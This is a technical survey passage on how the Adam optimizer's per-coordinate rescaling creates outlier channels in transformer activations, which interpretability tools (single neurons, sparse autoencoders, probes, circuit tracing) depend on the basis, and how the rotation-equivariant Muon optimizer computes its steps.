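Other optimizers have this problem too. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) considers update rules that apply one fixed function φ to each entry of the gradient. In two or more dimensions, such a rule is rotation-equivariant only if φ is linear, which makes the rule gradient descent with a constant learning rate.

The two-dimensional case shows why. Rotations leave a zero gradient unchanged, so they must also leave its update unchanged, which requires φ(0) = 0. The gradient (r, 0) then produces the update (φ(r), 0). Rotating by θ turns this gradient into (r cos θ, r sin θ) and must turn the update into (φ(r) cos θ, φ(r) sin θ). But the first entry of the rotated gradient's update is φ(r cos θ), so φ(r cos θ) = φ(r) cos θ for every θ. Therefore φ(s) = s·φ(r)/r for every s between −r and r, so φ is a straight line through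 zero on that interval.

The theorem covers only update rules without memory, so it does not apply directly to Adam. But Adam's first update is a constant times g/(|g| + ε), which is elementwise and nonlinear. That step violates equivariance, which is enough to show that Adam is not equivariant. The same argument applies to RMSProp, which keeps only Adam's average of squared gradients, and to Lion, which uses only signs.

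An optimizer can still adapt its step size without depending on the axes. Singh's "scalar-Adam" divides every weight's update by the same number, computed from the mean squared gradient over all the weights. Rotations do not change that mean, so the rule is rotation-equivariant. But it is much slower than Adam. In a test of recovering a hidden matrix from partial measurements, scalar-Adam needed about eight times as many steps to fit the data.

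### Rotating the residual stream during training

In 2023, Elhage and colleagues arrived at Adam by ruling out other explanations. They trained a transformer with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual-stream channels, and counted a channel as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 on a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such channels. The kurtosis of the activation vectors was far above 3, and applying a fixed random rotation to them brought it almost exactly to 3.

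The outliers remained after LayerNorm, the first suspected cause, was replaced with a version that has a single gain and does not subtract the mean. The model reached the same loss, and the tails were, if anything, heavier.

The second possible cause was numerical precision. Computers keep only a limited number of significant digits, so adding a small number to a large one discards part of the small one. A network might therefore do better if it kept large and small features in separate coordinates. With the single-gain normalization, the model's equations favour no axes, so rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream can change the loss only through rounding. When Elhage and colleagues did this to the trained model, the loss of about 3.02 nats (the standard unit for a language model's prediction error) changed by much less than it does between two training runs with different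 random seeds.

Rounding could still matter during training, so the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. The "shared rotation" model used the same rotation for every layer, while the "independent rotations" model used a separate one for every read and every write. Both models ended with essentially the same loss as the original, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

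The shared-rotation model still had outliers, though. When the researchers measured the vectors after the rotation, just before they enter an MLP layer, the tails were about as heavy as in the original model. This is expected because every layer in this model receives only rotated vectors, so in exact arithmetic it is the original model with the residual stream written in different coordinates. The outliers lie along the axes in which the layers store their weights, which are also the axes in which Adam computes its averages.

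In the independent-rotations model, the vectors entering the MLP layers had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in the early layers. In this model, a large value that one layer places on a single axis is spread over all of the next layer's axes. Elhage and colleagues inferred that outliers need many layers to build up the same channels. They suspected Adam because it was the strongest basis-dependent operation left after they had excluded the others, but they could not rule out another cause.

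### Replacing Adam

A more direct test is to train the same model with an optimizer that has no preferred axes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small batches of data, has none, with or without momentum, which averages past gradients. A transformer with 12 million parameters, trained with Adam on TinyStories, a dataset of synthetic children's stories, developed clear outlier channels, and its excess kurtosis rose above 100. When the same model was trained using SGD with momentum, its excess kurtosis stayed at about 0 throughout, though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *S2D* (2026), which proposes a training method that makes models easier to compress, relies on results of this kind when it calls outlier magnitudes "preventable artifacts".

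The comparison changes only the optimizer, so it is good evidence that Adam causes the outliers in that model. But the model is tiny and was trained on children's stories, which use a small vocabulary and simple grammar, so the result may not hold for larger models trained on more varied text. Training without Adam also doesn't always take 16 times as many steps. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports that a 160-million-parameter language model trained with SGD can match Adam on the same number of tokens if the batches are small enough and the other settings suit SGD.

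Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *From Attention to Activation*. They trained 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models on C4, a large collection of web text, and varied the optimizer but not the architecture. The table gives plain kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. They trained the two SGD models for eight times as many steps as the others.

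| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam, an optimizer designed by Kaul and colleagues, multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, runs the ordinary Adam calculation on the result, and rotates the step back before changing the weights. Each group of weights has its own rotation. OrthoAdam therefore keeps Adam's rescaling but applies it along axes unrelated to the network's own, and the outliers disappear with almost no loss of performance. This isolates the effect of the axes, which the comparison with SGD can't do because SGD has neither preferred axes nor rescaling. In the largest model Kaul and colleagues trained, with 1.4 billion parameters, the kurtosis on tokens after the first fell from 352 to 3.0, though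 that comparison changed the attention layers as well as the optimizer.

### Identical models that Adam separates

The experiments above infer Adam's dependence on the axes from the activations it produces. Singh tested this dependence directly, using the fact that an attention head's queries and keys can be rotated together without changing the model's output.

Singh trained small transformers, with two layers and four heads per layer, to add numbers modulo 47. Each model had a twin whose initial queries and keys were rotated by a random matrix in every head. The twins computed the same function at the start and trained on the same data in the same order. An equivariant optimizer should keep them equivalent throughout training, apart from rounding errors. To measure the effect of rounding, Singh also trained an unrotated copy whose initial weights were perturbed by about 10⁻⁷.

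With Adam, the rotated twins separated at the first step, when their outputs differed about 10,000 times as much as those of the slightly perturbed pair. By the end of training, the difference between the twins' matrices that determine the heads' dot products was 56% as large as the matrices themselves. With SGD and scalar-Adam, the rotated twins stayed as close as rounding allows. With Muon, they drifted apart later in training, but so did the perturbed pair.

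Rotating the queries and keys cannot change this product, so the final distance means that Adam had learned different attention patterns rather than merely relabelling the axes inside the heads. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, found that rotating the data can also change what Adam learns. They trained two-layer ReLU networks to separate two classes of points in the plane whose best boundary is bent. Adam learned a bent boundary from the original data. When they rotated the data by π/32, less than 6 degrees, it learned a straight boundary that classified worse than the straight one from gradient descent.

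Both studies show that Adam's result depends on the axes, but neither provides much evidence about outlier channels. In Singh's study, the rotations act inside the attention heads, not on the residual stream, and the task is far simpler than modelling language.

### Why rotating the stream is free but rotating all the weights is not

The independent-rotations model trained as well as the original, so Adam seems to gain nothing from the residual stream's own axes. But rotating the gradient of the whole network can slow Adam considerably, as Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*. They let Adam compute its step in the rotated space, then rotated the step back. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained 16% more slowly and a transformer image classifier trained 96% more slowly, while a convolutional image classifier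 was hardly affected. SGD performed identically with and without the rotation, as expected.

The difference lies in which weights the rotation mixes. For example, a common word's weight might have gradients of typical size 1, and a rare word's weight gradients of size 0.01. Adam divides each gradient by its own scale, so both weights take steps of about η. If a 45-degree rotation first mixes the two weights, both mixtures have gradients of typical size about 0.71, and Adam divides them by the same number. After the step is rotated back, the rare word's weight moves only 1% as far as the common word's, as it would under gradient descent. Rotating all the weights together produces many such mixtures, and Maes and colleagues confirmed that Adam's averages of squared gradients became more uniform.

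Limiting the rotation to weights that lead into the same neuron did not slow training, and GPT-2 even improved slightly. Rotating the whole table of token vectors hurt performance more than rotating any other component, but rotating within each token's own vector did no noticeable harm. Rotating the residual stream mixes weights in exactly these harmless ways wherever a layer reads from the stream or a token's vector enters it.

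The rotation also acts on the matrices that write to the stream, where it mixes weights leaving the same neuron. Maes and colleagues found that rotations of this kind slowed training somewhat when applied to every layer. However, they also rotated the matrices that read from the stream in a way that mixes the weights of different neurons, which the rotations of Elhage and colleagues never do. That probably explains the remaining difference.

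Adam's speed therefore seems to come from scaling updates differently for different tokens, neurons and types of weight. Scaling the 1,280 channels within one neuron's weights separately contributes little to the speed but appears to produce the outliers. If so, engineers could remove the outliers without losing Adam's advantages, as the OrthoAdam results also suggest.

### Attention sinks and normalization gains

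Large activations also have sources outside the optimizer. Softmax makes each attention head's weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still attend to something. Many heads attend mostly to the first token, called an attention sink, and its residual-stream vector often becomes much longer than those of other tokens.

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, reproduced this in transformers with one to three layers. In their artificial task, the next character usually depends only on the current one, but after any of three trigger characters the model must copy the character before the trigger. When there is nothing to copy, the attention head attends to the first token, forming an attention sink, and adds almost nothing to the stream. The very long vectors appeared only in models with at least three layers. Replacing softmax attention with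 ReLU attention removed both the sinks and the long vectors, while switching from Adam to SGD removed only the long vectors.

Rotations preserve length, so a long vector alone doesn't indicate a privileged basis. An outlier channel is large on many tokens, whereas an attention sink makes the vectors of particular tokens long, in whatever direction the model uses. The two overlap because the first token's largest values tend to fall in the outlier channels. Kaul and colleagues tried to separate them using a softmax with 1 added to the denominator, which lets a head's attention weights sum to less than 1. They trained 130-million-parameter GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with each combination of softmax and optimizer, and measured kurtosis separately for the first token and the rest.

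| Softmax | Optimizer | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, other tokens | Llama-2, first token | Llama-2, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Adam | 515 | 142 | 435 | 170 |
| Modified | Adam | 175 | 144 | 208 | 181 |
| Standard | OrthoAdam | 446 | 20 | 436 | 170 |
| Modified | OrthoAdam | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Kaul and colleagues conclude that attention sinks and outlier channels are unrelated. The GPT-2 results largely fit this conclusion, because the modified softmax reduced kurtosis mainly on the first token and OrthoAdam reduced it mainly on the others. The Llama-2 results do not fit, because OrthoAdam had no effect until the softmax was also modified. The two causes must therefore interact in at least some architectures.

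Giving each channel its own normalization gain also gives the axes a special role during training, even when Adam's own axes are random. Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with OrthoAdam and the modified softmax, and found a kurtosis of 3.0 with a single gain, 381 with a separate gain for each channel, and 188 with the usual LayerNorm. This is compatible with the outliers that Elhage and colleagues found without separate gains, because Adam can privilege the axes by itself.

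### How a few channels could become large

Adam does not always produce strong outliers, either. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) removed normalization from the inputs of attention and MLP layers. To keep training stable, they scaled down what each layer adds to the stream and normalized the queries and keys instead. They trained standard and modified models, each with 7 billion parameters, using AdamW, a common variant of Adam that handles weight decay differently. To measure outliers, they took each channel's typical size over many tokens and computed the kurtosis of those sizes, which is 1 when all channels are equally large. This kurtosis averaged more than 600 across the layers of the standard model but peaked below 10 in the modified one, which reached about the same loss.

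He and colleagues also derived an identity that helps to explain how the architecture and the optimizer interact. Let X be a table of activations with n tokens as rows and d channels as columns, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1, and let K be their kurtosis measure. Then

n²d·K + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Σₐ Xₐᵢ Xₐⱼ)² = Σₐ,ᵦ (xₐ · xᵦ)²

where i and j run over channels, a and b over tokens, and xₐ is the vector of token a. The right side is large when the vectors of different tokens are similar. The left side consists of a term for outliers and a term for correlations between channels, and at least one of them must then be large.

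Suppose every token has the same vector, so that the right side equals n²d². If that vector is (√d, 0, …, 0), then K equals d and the channels are uncorrelated. If it is (1, 1, …, 1), which is a rotation of the first vector, then K equals 1 and the correlations account for almost the entire sum. The architecture influences how similar the tokens become, but which of these two forms they take depends on whether something in training favours the axes. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues found that the layer with the strongest outliers, where K exceeded 1,000, also had the most similar tokens, with an average similarity above 0.8 (1 means identical).

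*Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that Adam tends to put this shared component into K. It compares Adam with SOAP, which runs Adam's calculation in axes derived from the gradients. The paper proves that, up to very small terms, the main second-order contribution to kurtosis growth is no larger in expectation for SOAP than for an optimizer that rescales each weight separately. He and colleagues found results consistent with this in language models. Switching from AdamW to SOAP reduced K from 43.6 to 5.1 in a 125-million-parameter model with standard normalization, even though they had already raised ε a thousandfold to weaken AdamW's rescaling. Smaller learning rates also reduced the outliers, and when they broke down how K changes at each step, they attributed most of its growth to terms of higher order in the learning rate. This may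 be why the first-step calculation shows no sign of outliers.

These results explain why K grows faster under Adam, but not why the growth is concentrated in a few dozen channels out of more than a thousand. Kaul and colleagues observed that the same channels are outliers whatever the input, and that the largest weights in the model act on those channels. Some channels may by chance become slightly larger than the others early in training, and Adam and the other layers may then amplify the difference, but no experiment has yet traced an outlier channel back to a chance difference of this kind.

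## Which interpretability tools depend on the basis

Replacing Adam or the elementwise activation function would change what a network's individual coordinates mean, but only some interpretability tools depend on individual coordinates. Most of the others look for directions, which keep their meaning when the whole space rotates. These tools need the network to represent features along directions that a researcher can find, and some also require that only a few of those directions be active on any one input.

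### What each tool requires

The most direct way to study a layer is one neuron at a time. A researcher reads the text that activates the neuron most strongly, describes what the passages share, and then ablates the neuron (replaces its value with zero or its average) to see how the output changes. In a layer without preferred axes, every coordinate would be an arbitrary mixture of features, so ablating one would disturb many features slightly, and describing it would be no better than describing a random direction.

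A linear probe is a list of weights w, fitted to labelled examples so that the weighted sum w·x predicts some property of the input, such as the grammatical number of a noun. A steering vector v is a direction added to the activations to change the model's behaviour. If a rotation R is applied to the activations, the probe Rw makes the same predictions as before, because (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x, and adding Rv has the same effect as adding v did before. The fitting procedure can still depend on the basis. For example, a penalty on the absolute values of the weights favours probes that use few coordinates, whereas a penalty on their squares treats all directions alike.

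Researchers also analyze weight matrices without running the network. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of parts, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another with a certain strength. Rotating the input turns W into WRᵀ, which rotates the read directions and leaves the strengths unchanged. The read directions are always perpendicular to one another, as are the write directions, so neither set can match features in superposition, whose directions overlap. Searching a matrix for individual large weights does depend on the axes, since a rotation would spread a single strong connection over many entries.

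Another method learns its own rotation. The researcher chooses a variable, such as whether a sentence's subject is plural, and trains an orthogonal matrix Q so that the first few coordinates of Qx hold that variable. The researcher tests this by copying those coordinates from one input's activations into another's and checking whether the model's answer changes as if the variable had changed. If R rotates the activations, QRᵀ picks out the same subspace.

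A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions at once, without labels. A transcoder uses a similar design to predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

| Tool | What it requires | What it loses if the activations rotate | What it loses if no sparse set of meaningful directions exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, describing or ablating single neurons | Features that lie along the axes | Most of the meaning of each coordinate | Simple descriptions of most neurons |
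| Sparse autoencoders and transcoders | Activations that are sums of a few directions from a fixed list | Nothing in principle, though training may end differently | The meaning of its features, although it still returns some |
| Linear probes and steering vectors | One direction that tracks the chosen property | Nothing, unless the fitting penalty favours the axes | Little, if that one direction exists |
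| Decompositions of weight matrices | Strong directions in the matrix that match what the layer does | Nothing for singular vectors, but much for methods that read single weights | The link between singular vectors and features |
| Learned rotations | A small subspace that holds the chosen variable | Nothing | Little, if that subspace exists |

Probes and learned rotations still work after both losses, but they find only properties that researchers already suspect and can label. Studying neurons and training autoencoders are the main ways to discover features that nobody has thought to look for. If a new design removed the preferred axes of the MLP layer, researchers would therefore depend more on autoencoders.

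### Why a sparse autoencoder is indifferent to rotation

Let x be an activation vector. A sparse autoencoder computes a code z, which lists the strength of every feature in its dictionary, and then a reconstruction x̂:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder E has one row for each feature, and the decoder D has one column for each feature, which is that feature's direction. The vectors b and c are learned biases. The function σ keeps the code sparse, for example with ReLU or by keeping only the k largest entries (TopK). Training minimizes

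‖x − x̂‖² + αL(z)

where L is an optional penalty on the code, such as the sum of its entries, and α sets the penalty's weight.

Now replace x by Rx for some rotation R, and replace E by ERᵀ, D by RD and c by Rc. The code does not change, because RᵀR is the identity:

σ(ERᵀRx + b) = σ(Ex + b) = z

The new reconstruction is the rotated copy of the old one:

RDz + Rc = R(Dz + c) = Rx̂

The loss does not change either, because rotations preserve lengths and the penalty depends only on z:

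‖Rx − Rx̂‖² + αL(z) = ‖x − x̂‖² + αL(z)

Every dictionary for the original activations therefore has a counterpart for the rotated ones, with the same features active on the same tokens at the same strengths. The reverse is also true, so the lowest achievable loss is the same for both. Rotation preserves the lengths of the decoder's columns, so they still meet the common requirement of length 1. For a transcoder, the input and output spaces can rotate separately, with the encoder ERᵀ using the input rotation and the decoder RD using the output rotation.

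The code z has a strongly privileged basis because σ acts on its entries, so the autoencoder supplies meaningful coordinates that the layer may lack. Stretching the space, however, can change which dictionary is best. If a researcher divides each channel by its own spread before training, errors in different channels count differently in the loss.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof doesn't show that training on the original and rotated activations finds corresponding dictionaries. That would require initial weights that favour no direction and an optimizer that is equivariant to rotation. Researchers usually train autoencoders with Adam, which is not. The loss has many local minima, so taking different steps on rotated activations can lead to a different dictionary. Any such difference should be compared with the difference between dictionaries trained from different random seeds.

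*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. With 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Autoencoders with ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features an autoencoder learns are a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model truly uses.

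Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this feature by feature. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the residual stream of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and changing only the initial weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. Among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best match would typically reach only about 0.15. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

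| Autoencoder | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Longer training did not eliminate the unstable features, whose share of the main TopK autoencoder levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. But they matter less than you would expect from their number. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and their descriptions more often mention spelling, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

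Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different autoencoders lie in much the same subspaces, though their individual directions differ. They reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 shared a two-dimensional plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions within a plane work equally well. Such ambiguity can therefore produce instability, but it may not account for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

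Adam's dependence on the axes could influence which of these equivalent sets the autoencoder learns. The seed experiments do not measure this, because all the autoencoders received their activations in the same axes. To test it directly, one could train one group on ordinary activations and another on rotated ones, rotate the second group's dictionaries back, and check whether features match less often between the groups than within them.

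The other gap in the proof is that an autoencoder returns a dictionary whether or not the activations contain a sparse set of meaningful directions. Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, leaving mostly unstable ones. Yet many of the features scored well on automatic interpretability tests, which check whether a language model can use a feature's description to pick out the text that activates it. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a feature is real, and agreement across seeds is a better test.

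### Neurons compared with autoencoder features

Most researchers turned to autoencoders in 2023, after papers by Cunningham and colleagues and by Bricken and colleagues proposed them as a remedy for neurons that mix features. The 2023 comparison on Pythia-70M also supported using them. These results show how easily a person or a model can describe each unit, but not how many units it takes to explain a model's behavior.

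Arora, Wu and colleagues made that comparison for Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that account for a behaviour, in this case subject-verb agreement, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each of four sentence patterns, they took 300 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. They estimated how much each unit contributed to the model's preference for the correct verb, kept the units that contributed most, and set all the others to their average values.

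They evaluated each circuit on 40 new pairs using two measures, faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference that remains when they ablate everything except the circuit. If the full model favours "have" over "has" by 5 points, the fully ablated model by 0, and the circuit alone by 4, the faithfulness is 0.8. Completeness is the share that remains when they ablate only the circuit, so it should be close to 0 for a good circuit.

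Earlier comparisons usually treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as its "neurons". These are coordinates of the residual stream, computed after the layer's final matrix has mixed the hidden values. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden values themselves, which are neurons in the usual sense, and needed circuits about 100 times smaller to reach similar scores. Results were similar on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

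Autoencoder features still had a small advantage until the researchers changed how they estimated each unit's contribution. Their first method averaged gradients over ten steps between one sentence and its counterpart. The second, called RelP, replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear approximation that is exact for the given input, and needs only one gradient calculation. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and circuits of neurons were as small as circuits of autoencoder features. The model has about 459,000 neurons, but the figure of 200 counts a neuron separately at each word.

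Arora and colleagues attribute the hundredfold gap to the elementwise activation function, which privileges the axes of the hidden layer but not those of the output. This fits the theory, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of rotation, because the final matrix also compresses 14,336 neurons into 4,096 coordinates. A cleaner test would be to rotate the hidden values and search for circuits among the rotated coordinates.

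A circuit can also be small when its neurons have more than one meaning. One neuron in the agreement circuit is negative on plural subjects in English and positive, less cleanly, on plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Gated layers allow this two-sided behaviour. On English sentences built from four patterns, only one of the neuron's roles appears, so it can look like a clean detector of plural subjects.

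Arora and colleagues also tested a harder task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. For Dallas, their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer in five of the six cases. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state. These interventions are good evidence that some neurons have specific effects, but they provide less evidence about the other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

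Neurons also have the practical advantage of needing no error term. An autoencoder never reconstructs its input perfectly, so a circuit of autoencoder features often has to include an error term that nobody can interpret. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated layers may have made neurons sparser, but they did not test this. Training can also increase sparsity further, as *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* does by forcing most weights to zero. If neurons in current models are as useful for tracing circuits as autoencoder features, researchers would lose more from a layer without preferred axes than the 2023 results implied.

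### How outlier channels get in the way

Preferred axes in the residual stream are often a nuisance. Researchers commonly compare two activation vectors u and v by their cosine similarity, u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The dot product is a sum over coordinates, so one very large coordinate can supply nearly all of it.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each coordinate contributes to the average cosine similarity between random words in four older models (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet), each with 768 coordinates. In two layers of XLNet, one coordinate contributed more than 99% of it. In the final layer, that coordinate had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the other coordinates vary independently, two such vectors have a cosine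 similarity of about 0.99 when that coordinate is included and 0.01 when it is removed.

The large channels also determined which words seemed more alike than others. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dominant channels and measured how much of the variation in the original similarities was explained by similarities computed without them. The result was only 3% in XLNet's last layer after removing one channel, and 23% in GPT-2's last layer after removing three. However, the channels that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that changed each model's predictions most when set to zero individually. The dominant channels' values followed punctuation and a word's position in the text. Standardizing each channel, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, made the similarities agree better with human judgments of word similarity.

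Large activations cause similar trouble for autoencoders. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that a good overall reconstruction score can hide large errors outside the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. If that component holds 90% of the variance, an autoencoder that reproduces it perfectly and captures only half of the remaining variance still explains 95% of the total. Ranking features by the effect of ablating them often selects ones that rebuild this component, and these features tend to differ between seeds. Routing the component around the autoencoder improved reconstruction of the rest of the activation and made the top-ranked features more reproducible.

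A large average activation can also stop features from ever being used. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the share of features that never activate was near zero for GPT-2 but over 70% for AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, with the same autoencoder settings. They measured the severity of outliers by

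γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖

where μ holds the mean of each channel and σ its standard deviation. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of features that were dead at the start of training in TopK autoencoders.

At the start of training, a feature's encoder row e points in a random direction, and the feature computes e·x. The mean shifts e·x by e·μ, typically about ‖μ‖/√d in size, while e·x varies between tokens by about ‖σ‖/√d, so γ is the ratio of the shift to the variation. With γ = 10 and no bias, about 38% of features would have an average e·x more than three standard deviations below zero, and ReLU would almost always set them to zero. Simon and colleagues found that dead features can revive once the autoencoder's bias has learned the mean, but that this takes too long when γ is high.

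An optimizer without preferred axes would not solve all these problems, because rotation alone does not change cosine similarity, γ, or the variance of the first principal component. If the 180 in XLNet's channel were spread evenly over all 768 coordinates, two random words would have the same cosine similarity as before. The large shared component causes these problems, and it is easier to find and correct when it lies on an axis. If it lies along a diagonal, standardizing each channel no longer isolates it, so researchers need a method that works in any basis, such as finding the principal components.

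Concentrating the mean in one channel rather than spreading it over all of them could affect training, although the best possible dictionary is the same. Adam moves each entry of the bias by roughly the learning rate per step, so a bias that starts at zero needs about 28 times as many steps to reach 180 in one channel as to reach 6.5 in each of 768 channels. Spreading the mean should therefore help Adam learn it.

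Whether a new optimizer helps with the rest depends on how it changes the shared component. The identity that He and colleagues derived implies that a lower kurtosis may mean only that the similarity between tokens has moved from outlier channels into correlations between channels. To know whether their tools will work better, researchers who replace Adam would need to measure the average similarity between tokens as well as the kurtosis.

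### Privilege that does not refer to axes

Guda, whose 2026 paper defines privilege in terms of the model's prediction, presents the evidence in a post on the forum LessWrong. The method starts with the residual stream and removes the direction that the output matrix assigns to the predicted token. It then finds the directions along which the remainder varies most across a set of prompts and groups them by variance.

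Guda tested the groups in ten instruction-tuned models by scrambling the activations within one group at every step of text generation, about 70% of the way through each network. Scrambling the highest-variance group changed the first token in 64% of prompts. Scrambling the next group usually left the first few tokens intact, and the first change came after about six tokens on average. When Guda scrambled a random 12-dimensional subspace, the first change came after about 23 tokens. Guda argues that the ordering of the groups should be called "privileged" because it predicts when and how the output changes.

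The evidence supports the narrower claim that high-variance directions matter more for the output than random ones. The random subspace is a weak control because it carries much less variance than the groups, and Guda concedes that it is "not a totally clean null". The predicted token's direction lies at 84–87° to the main directions of variance, which is unremarkable because almost any two directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. At that angle, removing the predicted direction should hardly change the main directions of variance, so ordinary principal components might produce the same behaviour.

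One measurement favours the prediction as a reference point. Guda estimated how tightly the activations fold within each group and found that folding decreases away from the prediction. Groups of the same size from ordinary principal components reproduced 80% of this trend on simple prompts but only 46% on the most varied ones. Guda has not yet repeated the analysis with the directions of other tokens, which would show whether the predicted token is special. GPT-OSS 120B is an exception, because scrambling its second group changed the first token more often than scrambling its highest-variance group. Guda also suggests that tests based on a model's output will reach a smaller part of models as they grow, but calls this a conjecture.

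## What Muon and other matrix optimizers change

If Adam's separate rescaling of every weight creates the outlier channels, an optimizer without preferred axes should prevent them. Gradient descent is rotation-equivariant, meaning it has no preferred axes, but it trains language models slowly. Muon, which Keller Jordan published in 2024, is also rotation-equivariant and trains faster than Adam, and the developers of several large models have adopted it. Switching to Muon alone removes only a small part of the outliers, because Adam usually still trains the embeddings and the normalization layers keep a separate gain for each channel. Muon also does not adjust its updates for individual neurons in the MLP layers and can leave some of them almost untrained. Newer versions correct this by giving each neuron its own scale again.

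### How Muon computes a step

Adam treats a weight matrix as a collection of separate numbers, while Muon treats it as a single object. At each step, Muon adds the gradient G to a running momentum M and changes the weights W by a multiple of M's polar factor:

M ← μM + G

W ← W − η polar(M)

Here μ controls how quickly old gradients fade, and η is the learning rate. The singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ separates M into directions (U and V) and strengths (the diagonal entries of Σ). The polar factor UVᵀ keeps the directions and sets every strength to 1. Muon therefore moves the weights equally far along every direction in M, whereas gradient descent moves them mostly along the strongest directions of the gradient.

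An exact decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates the polar factor with matrix multiplications, which GPUs perform quickly. It divides M by its overall size, which puts every singular value between 0 and 1, and then applies five rounds of the Newton-Schulz iteration:

X ← aX + bXXᵀX + c(XXᵀ)²X

Substituting UΣVᵀ for X turns the right-hand side into U(aΣ + bΣ³ + cΣ⁵)Vᵀ. The singular vectors stay the same, and each singular value s becomes as + bs³ + cs⁵. With a = 1.5, b = −0.5 and c = 0, for example, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Muon's developers chose coefficients that bring most values close to 1 within five rounds.

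*Gram Newton-Schulz*, a post about a faster implementation, estimates that this iteration takes between 2% and 17% of total training time, depending on the batch size and how the work is divided among GPUs. The faster version iterates on the square matrix XXᵀ, which is smaller than X for most layers, and cuts the iteration's running time by 40–50%. A more accurate polar factor can also be worth the extra computation. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) trained a 340-million-parameter model with several approximations and found that the more accurate ones reached a lower loss, with the exact decomposition reaching the lowest.

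### Why Muon has no preferred axes

Suppose someone rotates the outputs of a weight matrix by Q and its inputs by R. The gradient G then becomes QGR, and Muon's step should rotate in the same way:

polar(QGR) = Q polar(G) R

To prove this, write G = UΣVᵀ, so that QGR = (QU)Σ(VᵀR). Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so the columns of QU and the rows of VᵀR are still perpendicular unit vectors, and this is a singular value decomposition of QGR with the same strengths as G. Setting the strengths to 1 gives QUVᵀR, which is Q polar(G) R. The Newton-Schulz approximation has the same property because the inner rotations cancel in every term. For instance, (QGR)(QGR)ᵀ(QGR) = Q(GGᵀG)R. Momentum also preserves the property because it is a weighted sum of gradients that all rotate together.

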